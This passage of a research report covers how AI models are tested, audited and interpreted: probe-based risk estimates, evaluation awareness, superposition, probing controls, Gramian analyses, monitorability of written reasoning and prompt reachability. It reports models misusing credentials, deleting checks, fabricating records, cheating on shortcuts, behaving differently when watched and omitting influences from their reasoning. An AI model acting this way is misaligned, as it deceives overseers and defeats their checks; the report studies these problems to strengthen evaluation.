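The preprint contrasts these evaluators with one who has white-box access and can use a *probe*, a test on the model's activations that flags inputs on which the condition holds. The probe's *sensitivity* $\alpha_1$ is the share of such inputs that it flags, and its *specificity* $\alpha_0$ is the share of other inputs that it leaves unflagged. Its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate $R$ to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of a larger error, Srivastava gives a sufficient number of samples:

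$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}.$$

If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, $\gamma$ is 0.8. By the formula, an accuracy of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 61,700 test inputs and the same number of inputs from real use.

The last requirement makes the comparison unfair, because Srivastava does not give the black-box evaluators real inputs. With real inputs, they could run the model on a random sample and average the losses. By the inequality the preprint uses, 738 real inputs would give the same accuracy and confidence without a probe.

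The proof also contains a mistake. The preprint corrects the measured losses for the probe's errors, but the last step of the derivation drops a factor of $p$, so the theorem as printed is false for its own estimator. For the car that crashes on 10% of trips, the "corrected" estimate approaches 1.2% as the evaluator collects more samples, even if snow is as common in the tests as in real use. A repaired version would still require real inputs and knowledge of the probe's sensitivity, which an evaluator can measure only with examples in which the condition holds.

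So the preprint doesn't establish that white-box access overcomes the limits on black-box testing. Its sound part, the passive bound, shows how much an evaluator loses by not seeing real use. Probes may still be useful for other reasons, such as flagging a dangerous condition before any harm occurs.

### What targeted tests and prior knowledge add

One objection is that these bounds describe the worst case, while testers know a good deal about where models fail. Srivastava concedes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions.

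Targeted testing can find a rare failure with far fewer tests than random testing. Suppose a tester lists 500 suspicious conditions, such as an unusual language or a date in the future, and runs ten tests of each. If one of those conditions reliably causes a failure, the 5,000 tests will find it. Random testing would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of meeting a condition that occurs once in a million inputs. Targeted tests can also improve an estimate of risk if the tester knows how common each condition is in use. For the car, 3,000 drives in snow without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate in snow. Since snow accounts for 10% of trips, failures in snow could then add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

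But targeted tests that find no failures cover only the conditions on the list. The rule of three can't extend the result to other conditions, because the tests are no longer a random sample of use. If the failure depends on something like the combination lock's code, knowing the kind of trigger is not enough to find it.

Developers combine random and targeted methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which the company deliberately searches for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which have large computing budgets, found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, deleted checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. These discoveries are useful, but a search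 for the worst behaviour cannot measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

Suppose experience with similar models suggests that one in a hundred has a failure that depends on a one-in-a-million condition. After 100,000 clean random tests, the probability that a new model has this failure falls only from 1% to 0.91%, because a faulty model would probably have passed too. Nearly all of the tester's confidence comes from the earlier experience, so that confidence is justified only if the new model resembles the old ones. A change in the training method could make that experience irrelevant without changing the test results.

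### When a system can distinguish a test from real use

A model may behave well when a prompt looks like a test and badly otherwise. If every test prompt looks like a test, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ stays at 1 and the passive bound doesn't shrink, however many tests are run. The rule of three still bounds the failure rate in tests, but not in real use.

*Second-order cybernetics* is the branch of cybernetics that counts the observer as part of the system. Heinz von Foerster, who argued that outsiders cannot analyse non-trivial machines, distinguished in the 1970s between the cybernetics of observed systems and the cybernetics of observing systems. A nervous patient's blood pressure may be higher when a doctor measures it than at home, so the reading depends on both the patient and the doctor. Likewise, a test score depends on both the model and the test. Changing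 the test's appearance can change the score even if the task and the weights stay the same.

Testers don't need to accept the conclusion of some writers in this tradition that objective knowledge of a system is impossible. In Ashby's terms, the clues that reveal a test are inputs that the observer forgot to list, and an experimenter can vary them like any other input. In practice, though, nobody has a complete list of these clues. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replayed real conversations can reveal the test if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent.

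Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use *evaluation awareness*, a term that does not imply consciousness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. They measured how well each model did by the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one, counting ties as half. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

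Choices in the method can distort such figures. Some models' real conversations look more like tests than other models' do, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answer honestly, and they take their transcripts of real use from public collections, which may differ from any company's traffic. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The newest models in the study, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, already have several successors.

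Many developers instead count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is in a test, which can miss many cases where the model has recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that activations in six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The activations might partly reflect differences in style, since the real prompts were ordinary chats and the test prompts came from standard benchmarks. Even so, the study gives little reason to treat the absence of such signs as evidence that a model has not detected the test.

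Reported rates of evaluation awareness are high in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's white-box analysis of its audits. Internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that these percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

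### Which way the scores move

Some experiments support the suspicion that models behave better in tests, which would make safety scores too favourable. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study of ten mostly older models that had to follow a rule at the expense of a value such as sympathy. Averaged over 32 values, compliance differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between prompts that said someone might monitor the answers and prompts that said nobody would.

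In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

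OpenAI's comparison with real use found the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examined whether six models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, both in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, which also says that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models said in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

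This seems to have happened because the models often misjudged what the test was for. Many ignored the warnings, which they took to be planted instructions meant to trick them. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% of those in which they thought it was resisting planted instructions. These groups of attempts might have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it.

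The test cases only approximately matched real ones. Still, the experiment rules out a uniform correction, such as subtracting ten points from every safety score, because the direction of the error depends on what the test appears to measure. Finding the size of the error for a given test requires comparing it with real use, the same information that Srivastava's passive evaluator lacks. For rare and serious failures, that comparison can't be made until the harm has occurred.

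### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need access to a model's internals. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of trying inputs blindly. Auditors can also examine the activations, or train the model further to see whether a dangerous ability was merely suppressed. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results, which help an auditor decide which conditions to test.

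*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, let the auditor try new inputs, and carry less risk than handing over the weights. The paper also claims that test results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is true for the exact inputs tested if the system handles the auditor's queries like any other user's. The guarantee does not hold if the model responds to signs of an audit or the provider gives the auditor a different version.

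The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither considers black-box testing unnecessary or always enough. The passive bound supports one part of Casper and colleagues' case in particular. If an auditor's tests miss a condition that is common in use, a representative sample of real inputs could be more useful than the weights. Sharing the sample raises concerns about users' privacy rather than theft of the model.

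In November 2026, OpenAI began to give some auditors more than black-box access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, an independent evaluation group, describes a six-week project in which its staff work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flaws in scoring. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also lists Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the project, they may see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question the researchers responsible.

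thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The limits on publication also affect what readers can learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

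## Looking inside a neural network

An assessor who can read all of a model's activations still has to work out what they represent. A language model with 7 billion weights computes several hundred thousand activations for each token. Interpreting them one neuron at a time is often misleading, and finding that the activations encode a fact doesn't show that the model uses it.

### More features than neurons

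A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own *neuron*, the unit that computes one activation. A network can instead represent each feature as a *direction*, a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons. A layer with two neurons has at most two perpendicular directions, but it can represent a third feature by using directions that overlap, which is called *superposition*.

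Suppose a layer with two neurons represents features A, B and C by three directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When several features are present, their activation patterns add together. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
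|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted readings of −0.5 are *interference*. If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, as many networks do, it reads any single feature perfectly. If B and C are both present, it reads each at half strength. If all three are present, the activations are the same as when none are, so no later layer can tell these two cases apart. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

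Neuron 2 shows why single neurons are misleading. It is positive for B and negative for C, so it has no single meaning. It is zero both when neither is present and when both are, so an observer who recorded only this neuron would conclude that B and C were absent from inputs that contained both.

Larger layers can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions. A standard probability argument shows that a layer with 10,000 neurons can fit at least ten billion directions, with every pair between 84 and 96 degrees apart. Two random directions in such a layer typically interfere by about 1% of the signal. If 100 other features are present, their combined interference is about 10% of the signal, which is small enough to ignore when reading a feature. If 10,000 are present, the interference is about as large as the signal. This calculation does not show how many features a trained network actually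 has.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass five features through two neurons. When the features were usually present together, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, they stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

To find such directions in a large model, researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a long list of directions. A good reconstruction shows that a few directions are enough to describe each set of activations, but not that the model itself represents the world in the same categories. A longer list often splits one direction into several.

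### What a probe finds

If the observer already knows which feature to look for, a *linear probe* is simpler. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a yes or a no. The observer sets the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

A layer can contain a fact that a simple probe can't extract. A successful probe is also easy to overinterpret, because a fact can be easy to extract from a layer even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a network judges whether film reviews are positive. One neuron is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and another is 1 for long reviews and 0 for short ones. The output depends only on the first neuron, and all four kinds of review are equally common.

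- A probe for length is right every time, although the network's verdict never depends on length.
- A probe for "either positive or long, but not both" can do no better than 75%, because no weighted sum of the two neurons separates the cases, as with the staircase light. Yet the two activations fix the answer exactly.
- A probe for the verdict is right every time, and changing the neuron it reads changes the output.

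In terms of usable information, the second fact is present, but a linear reader cannot fully use it. The network uses only the third fact, and the probes' scores alone would not show this.

A probe can also appear to detect a property that is merely correlated with the one it reads. If nine in ten positive reviews were long and nine in ten negative ones were short, a probe that read only the first neuron could predict length correctly 90% of the time. The observer can test for this by using examples in which positive reviews are as likely to be short as long.

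A powerful probe may also learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned the random labels, so success on them measures how much the probe can memorise. If a probe identifies parts of speech 97% of the time, that is weak evidence about the network if it also predicts random labels 92% of the time, and much stronger evidence if it predicts them only 60% of the time. Another check is to run the probe on an untrained network of the same design.

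To find out whether the model uses a fact, the observer has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. For a direction $v$ of length 1, replacing the activations $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

removes everything that points along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. (Activation steering adds a direction instead of removing one.) This test needs a control too. Removing a random direction of similar size shows how much damage any interference would do. If the output doesn't change, the network may still have used the fact, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

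A network trained on the board game Othello passed both kinds of test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained it only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Linear probes misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty about 20% of the time, while nonlinear probes did so only 1.7% of the time. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe reported a different board. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the board information the probe had found.

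The 20% error came from what the probes were trained to detect, not from the network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, which combine in the same way as in the staircase light example. An observer who had probed only for black and white might have concluded that the network lacked a simple representation of the board.

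### Control theory applied to the layers

An observer can also measure a network with the Gramians of control theory, which, unlike probes, do not need labels. Layers take the place of time steps. A pattern of activation is *reachable* if inputs can produce it, and *observable* if changing it affects the output.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, calculates the controllability and observability of each neuron in a network with one input, two layers of two neurons each and one output. He chose the weights himself and examined how the network responds to small changes when the input is 0.5. A neuron's controllability is the square of its response to the input, and its observability is the square of the output's response to the neuron. He combines the controllability and observability Gramians to get a direction, or *mode*, that links input to output, and scores each neuron by its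 share of that mode.

The last column of the table was calculated for this report from Moon's published figures, using the chain rule. It gives the share of the output's response that passes through each neuron, and the shares in each layer add up to 100%.

| Neuron | Controllability | Observability | Moon's importance score | Share of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.548 | 0 | 0.191 | 69% |
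| Layer 1, second | 0.056 | 0 | 0.020 | 31% |
| Layer 2, first | 0.215 | 0.474 | 0.075 | 111% |
| Layer 2, second | 0.005 | 0.192 | 0.002 | −11% |

The first neuron of the first layer carries little more than twice as much of the response as its neighbour, but Moon's score makes it almost ten times as important, and he concludes that it dominates. The score exaggerates the difference for two reasons. Moon counts only direct effects on the output, so both neurons in the first layer get an observability of zero, although everything the network does passes through them. And in a network with a single input, the mode is the list of the neurons' responses to that input. The score therefore ranks the neurons by controllability alone.

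His second network has six hidden neurons and shows that importance depends on the input. Its strongest mode has a value of 0.198 for one input and 0.060 for another that drives many neurons towards zero, where they hardly respond. However, his figures for the second input don't match the published weights. Controllability does drop when recalculated from those weights, but for the first neuron it drops much further than he reports, to about 0.002 rather than 0.110.

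Like the Gramians of the circuit that Islam and Bhadani studied, these measurements are local, so each one describes the network only near a single input. Moon has also not tested the method on a large model. A full Gramian for a million neurons would have a trillion entries, and he suggests approximations that would avoid calculating it.

#### Compressing a network

Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, average over many inputs instead of choosing one. For each layer, a first matrix $G_c$ records how much the activations vary along each direction across a sample of images. A second, $G_o$, records how strongly the network's output scores respond to a small change in each direction. They combine the two as

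$$G_c^{1/2}\, G_o\, G_c^{1/2}$$

and count how many directions they need to account for all but one ten-thousandth of the total.

A made-up layer with three neurons shows the reason for combining the matrices. If the neurons vary independently and affect different outputs, the calculation reduces to multiplying two numbers for each neuron.

| Neuron | Variation | Effect on output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
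| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |

An observer who measured only variation would need neurons 1 and 2 to keep 99.9% of the total, and one who measured only effects would need neurons 1 and 3. An observer who used the product of the two measures would need only neuron 1.

The researchers tested this on two image classifiers, one that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and one that sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

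| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the hidden layers | 1,024 | 4,608 |
| Directions that vary | 998 | 4,319 |
| Directions that affect the output | 661 | 2,199 |
| Directions kept by the combined test | 277 | 1,339 |
| Accuracy of the full network | 96.60% | 54.45% |
| Accuracy using only the kept directions | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| Accuracy of a new, smaller network | 95.45% | 54.44% |

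In the last hidden layer of both networks, only ten directions affect the output. Ten is the maximum because the layer feeds ten output scores through weighted sums, so it can affect them in at most ten independent ways. In the photograph classifier, the other 502 of the layer's 512 directions have no effect on any answer. Activations vary along almost every direction, so looking at them alone would suggest that nearly all are in use.

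The row for the kept directions is the best evidence about the original networks. For that row, the researchers ran the trained network with everything outside the chosen directions removed, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

The smaller networks are less informative about how the original networks work. Hamadouche and Hussain set the width of each layer in a new network to the number of directions kept in that layer of the original, then trained the new network from scratch. The new network for the digits had 106,323 weights instead of 400,906. The one for the photographs had 1.7 million instead of 10 million and ran about three times as fast. But a new network may solve the task in a different way. Hamadouche and Hussain also didn't test new networks of the same size with widths chosen by another rule, so the good accuracy might be due to the smaller size being sufficient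 rather than to the particular widths. Cutting neurons from the trained photograph network to reach the same widths reduced its accuracy to 11.40%, barely better than guessing. Further training raised it to 55.22%, which was higher than the accuracy of the network trained from scratch.

These cases are small. The photograph classifier treats an image as a plain list of numbers and is far less accurate than networks designed for images. The researchers say that applying the method to the *transformers* behind most language models would require further design work, starting with deciding what to count as the state.

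The method can also miss directions that are rarely active, which matters for safety. The researchers measured variation on 2,000 digits and 10,000 photographs. A direction that became active only under a condition met once in a million inputs would probably not appear in either sample, and the test would classify it as unreachable. The researchers acknowledge that their counts may miss directions that become important when the inputs change.

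#### Larger language models

The largest models in this line of work have 2.8 billion weights. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* gives each token in a text an *influence score*, which combines how strongly the token changes a Mamba model's state, how long the change lasts and how much it affects later outputs. In three models, recent tokens had the most influence, and most of that influence came from the middle and later layers. Content words, such as nouns, had more influence than words such as "the" in only one of the two larger models.

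The study treats the score as a stand-in for a model's capacity because the score rose with model size and training data, but three models are too few to establish that. The score also measures only potential influence. In Mamba, the matrices that update the state depend on the text, so replacing a word changes the matrices used to calculate the score. An observer who wants to know what a word did in a particular case has to change it and run the model again.

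### Written reasoning as an output channel

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than activations are to interpret. However, it is an output and doesn't show the model's internal state directly. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while one layer of 4,096 activations, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. This difference doesn't prove that anything is hidden, since the weights and the full text still determine the activations. But most monitors read the text for its ordinary meaning, and the text may not mention a fact that changed the answer.

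Chen, Benton and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) measured such omissions by adding hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer, and checking whether the model mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both. A hint in a multiple-choice question is also a mild influence, which a model can follow without writing out any steps. A task that requires many steps may force the model to write out more of its reasoning.

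*Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. Such a decline is hard to notice from the monitor's record alone. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 8 of them. If a later model cheats just as often but mentions it half as much, the monitor catches 4, and cheating seems to have halved. To distinguish less cheating from reduced monitorability, the developer needs cases where it knows from other evidence that the model cheated, such as tasks with a planted shortcut.

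Reading a model's activations may help where its written reasoning is incomplete. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied *verbalizable* representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. A model may leave such a state out of its reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the text would then miss it.

### Information that no check can confirm

Probes, interventions and monitors all have to be checked against known answers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *inaccessible information* for information a model has when no such check is available. *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines it roughly as any information a model has that an outsider cannot reliably learn. The model may use this information, but the outsider cannot tell a true account of it from a convincing false one.

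This happens when nobody can check an account directly or build a second, trusted model to check it. Suppose a model predicts that Alice will refuse ice cream and explains that she is depressed. Nobody can look up whether she is depressed. A long-range hurricane forecast is easier to assess, because researchers can test a forecaster on short-term weather and then, with some risk, extend their trust to longer forecasts.

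Training a model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because people reward the explanations that convince them. Suppose human judges are wrong about 3% of the training questions. A model that always gives its true view agrees with them on 97%, while one that predicts what the judges will think can agree on every question. Training would favour the model that predicts the judges. *Introduction to inaccessible information* adds that this policy may also be simpler, because the model can already predict what people find convincing, whereas to explain itself honestly it needs an extra mechanism to translate its internal state into human terms.

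The same introduction gives an example in which a false explanation sounds more plausible than the true one. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because he refuses it every third day, but its stated explanation is that he refuses it on cold days, and today is cold. Someone who judges the two explanations only by how plausible they sound may choose the wrong one. Someone who can rerun the model can keep the day the same but make the weather warm. If the model still predicts a refusal, the stated explanation was false. Experiments of this kind reveal what a prediction depends on, but they can't show whether the model is right about Bob.

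Translation may fail even if the model is honest. Suppose microscopic machines that no human has imagined make Alice cough. A model that answers in human terms may say "she is ill", because a person who saw the same signs would say so. Christiano argues that such failures may be tolerable if people can still recognise the consequences. A model could then protect people from the machines without being able to explain them.

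One reader of the introduction objects that its examples name the missing fact. If a fact didn't fit human concepts, nobody could say what was missing, and the model might contain nothing that corresponds to the question. The Othello probes give some support to this worry, since they worked better when pieces were labeled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) than when they were labeled "black". In that case, researchers knew the rules of the game and could check each answer against the board.

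Christiano's remedies include labelling the questions that people get wrong more carefully, and scoring a comparison between two answers only when the judges are confident which is better. Both reduce the reward for imitating mistakes, but only on questions where somebody can eventually find the right answer. He also describes an ideal overseer that knows everything the model might reasonably know. According to the introduction, this ideal has no formal definition, and nobody knows whether such an overseer is possible. The introduction also claims that powerful models will be inaccessible by default, but this claim is based on reasoning about how training works, not on measurement.

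### Whether opening a box only reveals more boxes

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argued in *Behind the Curtain* (1997) that a black box is a device observers use to explain a change, rather than an object with hidden contents. They see one signal go in and a different one come out, and they invent a mechanism between the two. In his example, a box turns 1 into 3, 3 into 5 and 5 into 7. "Add two" fits the record, but it doesn't guarantee that 7 will give 9. In *Darkening the Black Box*, he says that each box may be made up of further boxes and observers, so "whitening" a box by learning its behaviour is an illusion.

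*All Boxes Are Black* (2020) applies this to machine learning and argues that any opening of the box will be "local and ephemeral". It recommends instead examining the choices people make about a machine, such as which data to give it and where to use it.

Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, replies that the nesting has to end. Moore's four-state machine is unpredictable to someone who doesn't know its state, but it consists of two fixed tables, one for the output and one for the next state. Each table by itself is perfectly predictable. Nizami argues that such a box has white boxes at its core.

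A neural network fits Nizami's description very well, but it also shows why the reply isn't enough. Each neuron adds up weighted numbers and applies a simple function to the total, which anybody can understand completely. So the nesting does end, but understanding each neuron doesn't explain how millions of them work together.

Glanville is right about an observer who has only a record. No finite protocol rules out a change in the next reading, as the lamp box with twenty extra relays showed. The argument is weaker against an observer who has the weights and can calculate the network's response to 7 without waiting to see it. A network whose weights no longer change also isn't "ephemeral", because a finding about those weights remains true for every exact copy.

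People have sometimes understood part of a network well enough to answer the question they had. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that it represents numbers as angles and adds them by turning around a circle, as a clock does with hours. Removing the parts of the calculation they had identified ruined its answers, while removing the rest did no harm. The network can receive only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ different questions, so an observer can check every one. An observer can also accept this explanation without knowing how the processor's transistors work.

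The criticism that such findings are local is fairer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with a slightly different design can learn another method for the same sums. An observer who understood the first network and tested the second only from outside would see the same correct answers, but would be wrong about how the second network produced them.

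## Steering a trained model towards chosen outputs

People usually steer a trained model without knowing how it works inside. They reword a prompt until the reply suits them, or they change the activations while the model runs. Control theory asks which outputs such changes can produce at all. A model's *reachable set* contains every output that some permitted input can produce from a given starting text:

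$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\,\mathcal{U}) = \{\,y : \text{some } u \in \mathcal{U} \text{ makes the model produce } y \text{ from } x_0\,\}.$$

Suppose a model answers three questions with "yes" or "no", and its operator may put one of three instructions in front of each question.

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | yes | no | yes |
| Question B | no | no | yes |
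| Question C | no | no | no |

For questions A and B both answers are reachable, and for question C only "no" is. The operator might have any of three aims:

- *Making an output possible* takes one input that works. "Yes" is possible for questions A and B.
- *Making an output reliable* takes an input that works for every starting text, or nearly every one. The operator can always get "no", but not "yes".
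- *Ruling an output out* requires every permitted input to fail. To rule out "yes", the operator would have to forbid instructions 1 and 3. A tester who tried only instruction 2 would never see a "yes" and might wrongly conclude that the model cannot give one.

### Short prompts that change the next token

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how often a short prompt could make a language model produce a chosen next token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would produce it when placed before the passage. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which always picked the most likely token. For longer prompts, the search used the model's weights to find which changes would make the target more likely.

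| Target for the next token | How often the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | Over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | At least 85% |
| A token chosen at random from the whole vocabulary (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

The article's own next token is the easiest target because the model often already rates it as likely. All three figures are minimums. The search could have missed a prompt that works, so the 54% failure rate for random targets doesn't show that those tokens are unreachable.

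Adding a prompt of four tokens or fewer made some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely. A prompt can do this because a token's probability depends on the text before it. "Banana" is very unlikely after "The capital of France is", but it becomes much more likely if an instruction to answer every question with a fruit comes first. Among the randomly chosen target tokens for which the search found a working prompt, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones did.

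If a model chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeating a prompt also raises the chance of getting a chosen output. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts. A low probability under ordinary prompts therefore does not rule out an output.

The number of possible prompts limits which long outputs a prompt can produce. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 16 bits per token, so there are $2^{160}$ prompts of ten tokens. By the law of requisite variety, that is more than enough to choose any single next token. But there are $2^{1600}$ texts of a hundred tokens. A model that always picks the most likely token gives one reply to each prompt, so ten-token prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of those texts.

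### A condition that puts an output out of reach

A failed search can't prove that no prompt works. Bhargava and colleagues proved a condition that can, but only for a single *self-attention layer*, the part of a language model where tokens exchange information. Each token contributes a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the layer's output is a weighted average of the arrows. To reach a target output, the prompt's arrows have to cancel the part of the starting text's average that points away from the target. If that part has length $d$, a prompt of $k$ tokens cannot cancel it when

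$$d > k\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{w\,a}{g}.$$

Here $w$ is the largest weight a prompt token can receive, $a$ is the length of the longest arrow it can contribute, and $g$ is the total weight of the tokens in the starting text. Suppose $d$ is 3, $w$ is 4, $a$ is 5 and $g$ is 20. Each prompt token can then cancel at most 1 unit, so no two-token prompt can reach the target. A three-token prompt meets the condition but may still fail, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

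A language model has dozens of these layers, with other operations between them. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to a complete model, so it doesn't rule out steering one to any particular reply.

### Reaching a meaning instead of an exact text

Most users want a reply with a certain meaning and don't mind how the model words it. The model is much more likely to produce an acceptable reply than one exact wording. If it gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability of 90%, the chance of getting that exact reply is about 1 in 38,000. But if 10,000 paraphrases are each as likely as that one, the chance of getting one of them is about 27%.

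*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. It counts a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads to that sentence with probability close to 1 in a finite number of steps. This is much stricter than reachability. A model can produce any sequence of tokens at a high enough level of randomness, though nearly all are extremely unlikely.

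Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable when restricted to meanings. This depends on their postulate that the model pairs meanings one to one, so that all inputs leading to a given reply mean the same thing. "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 3 + 1?" seem to be a counterexample, since they have different meanings but the same answer. Soatto and colleagues call the postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that nobody can yet test it at the necessary scale. They also prove that the latest tokens of a conversation are controllable if, with the rest of the context fixed, each choice of one user token produces a different next token from the model. GPT-2 doesn't seem to meet this condition, since different hidden tokens often led to identical text in Liu and colleagues' tests.

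Bhargava and colleagues object that restricting the theory to meaningful sentences limits its practical use. An attacker can type gibberish, and automated searches often find prompts that no person would write.

### Keeping a model away from an output

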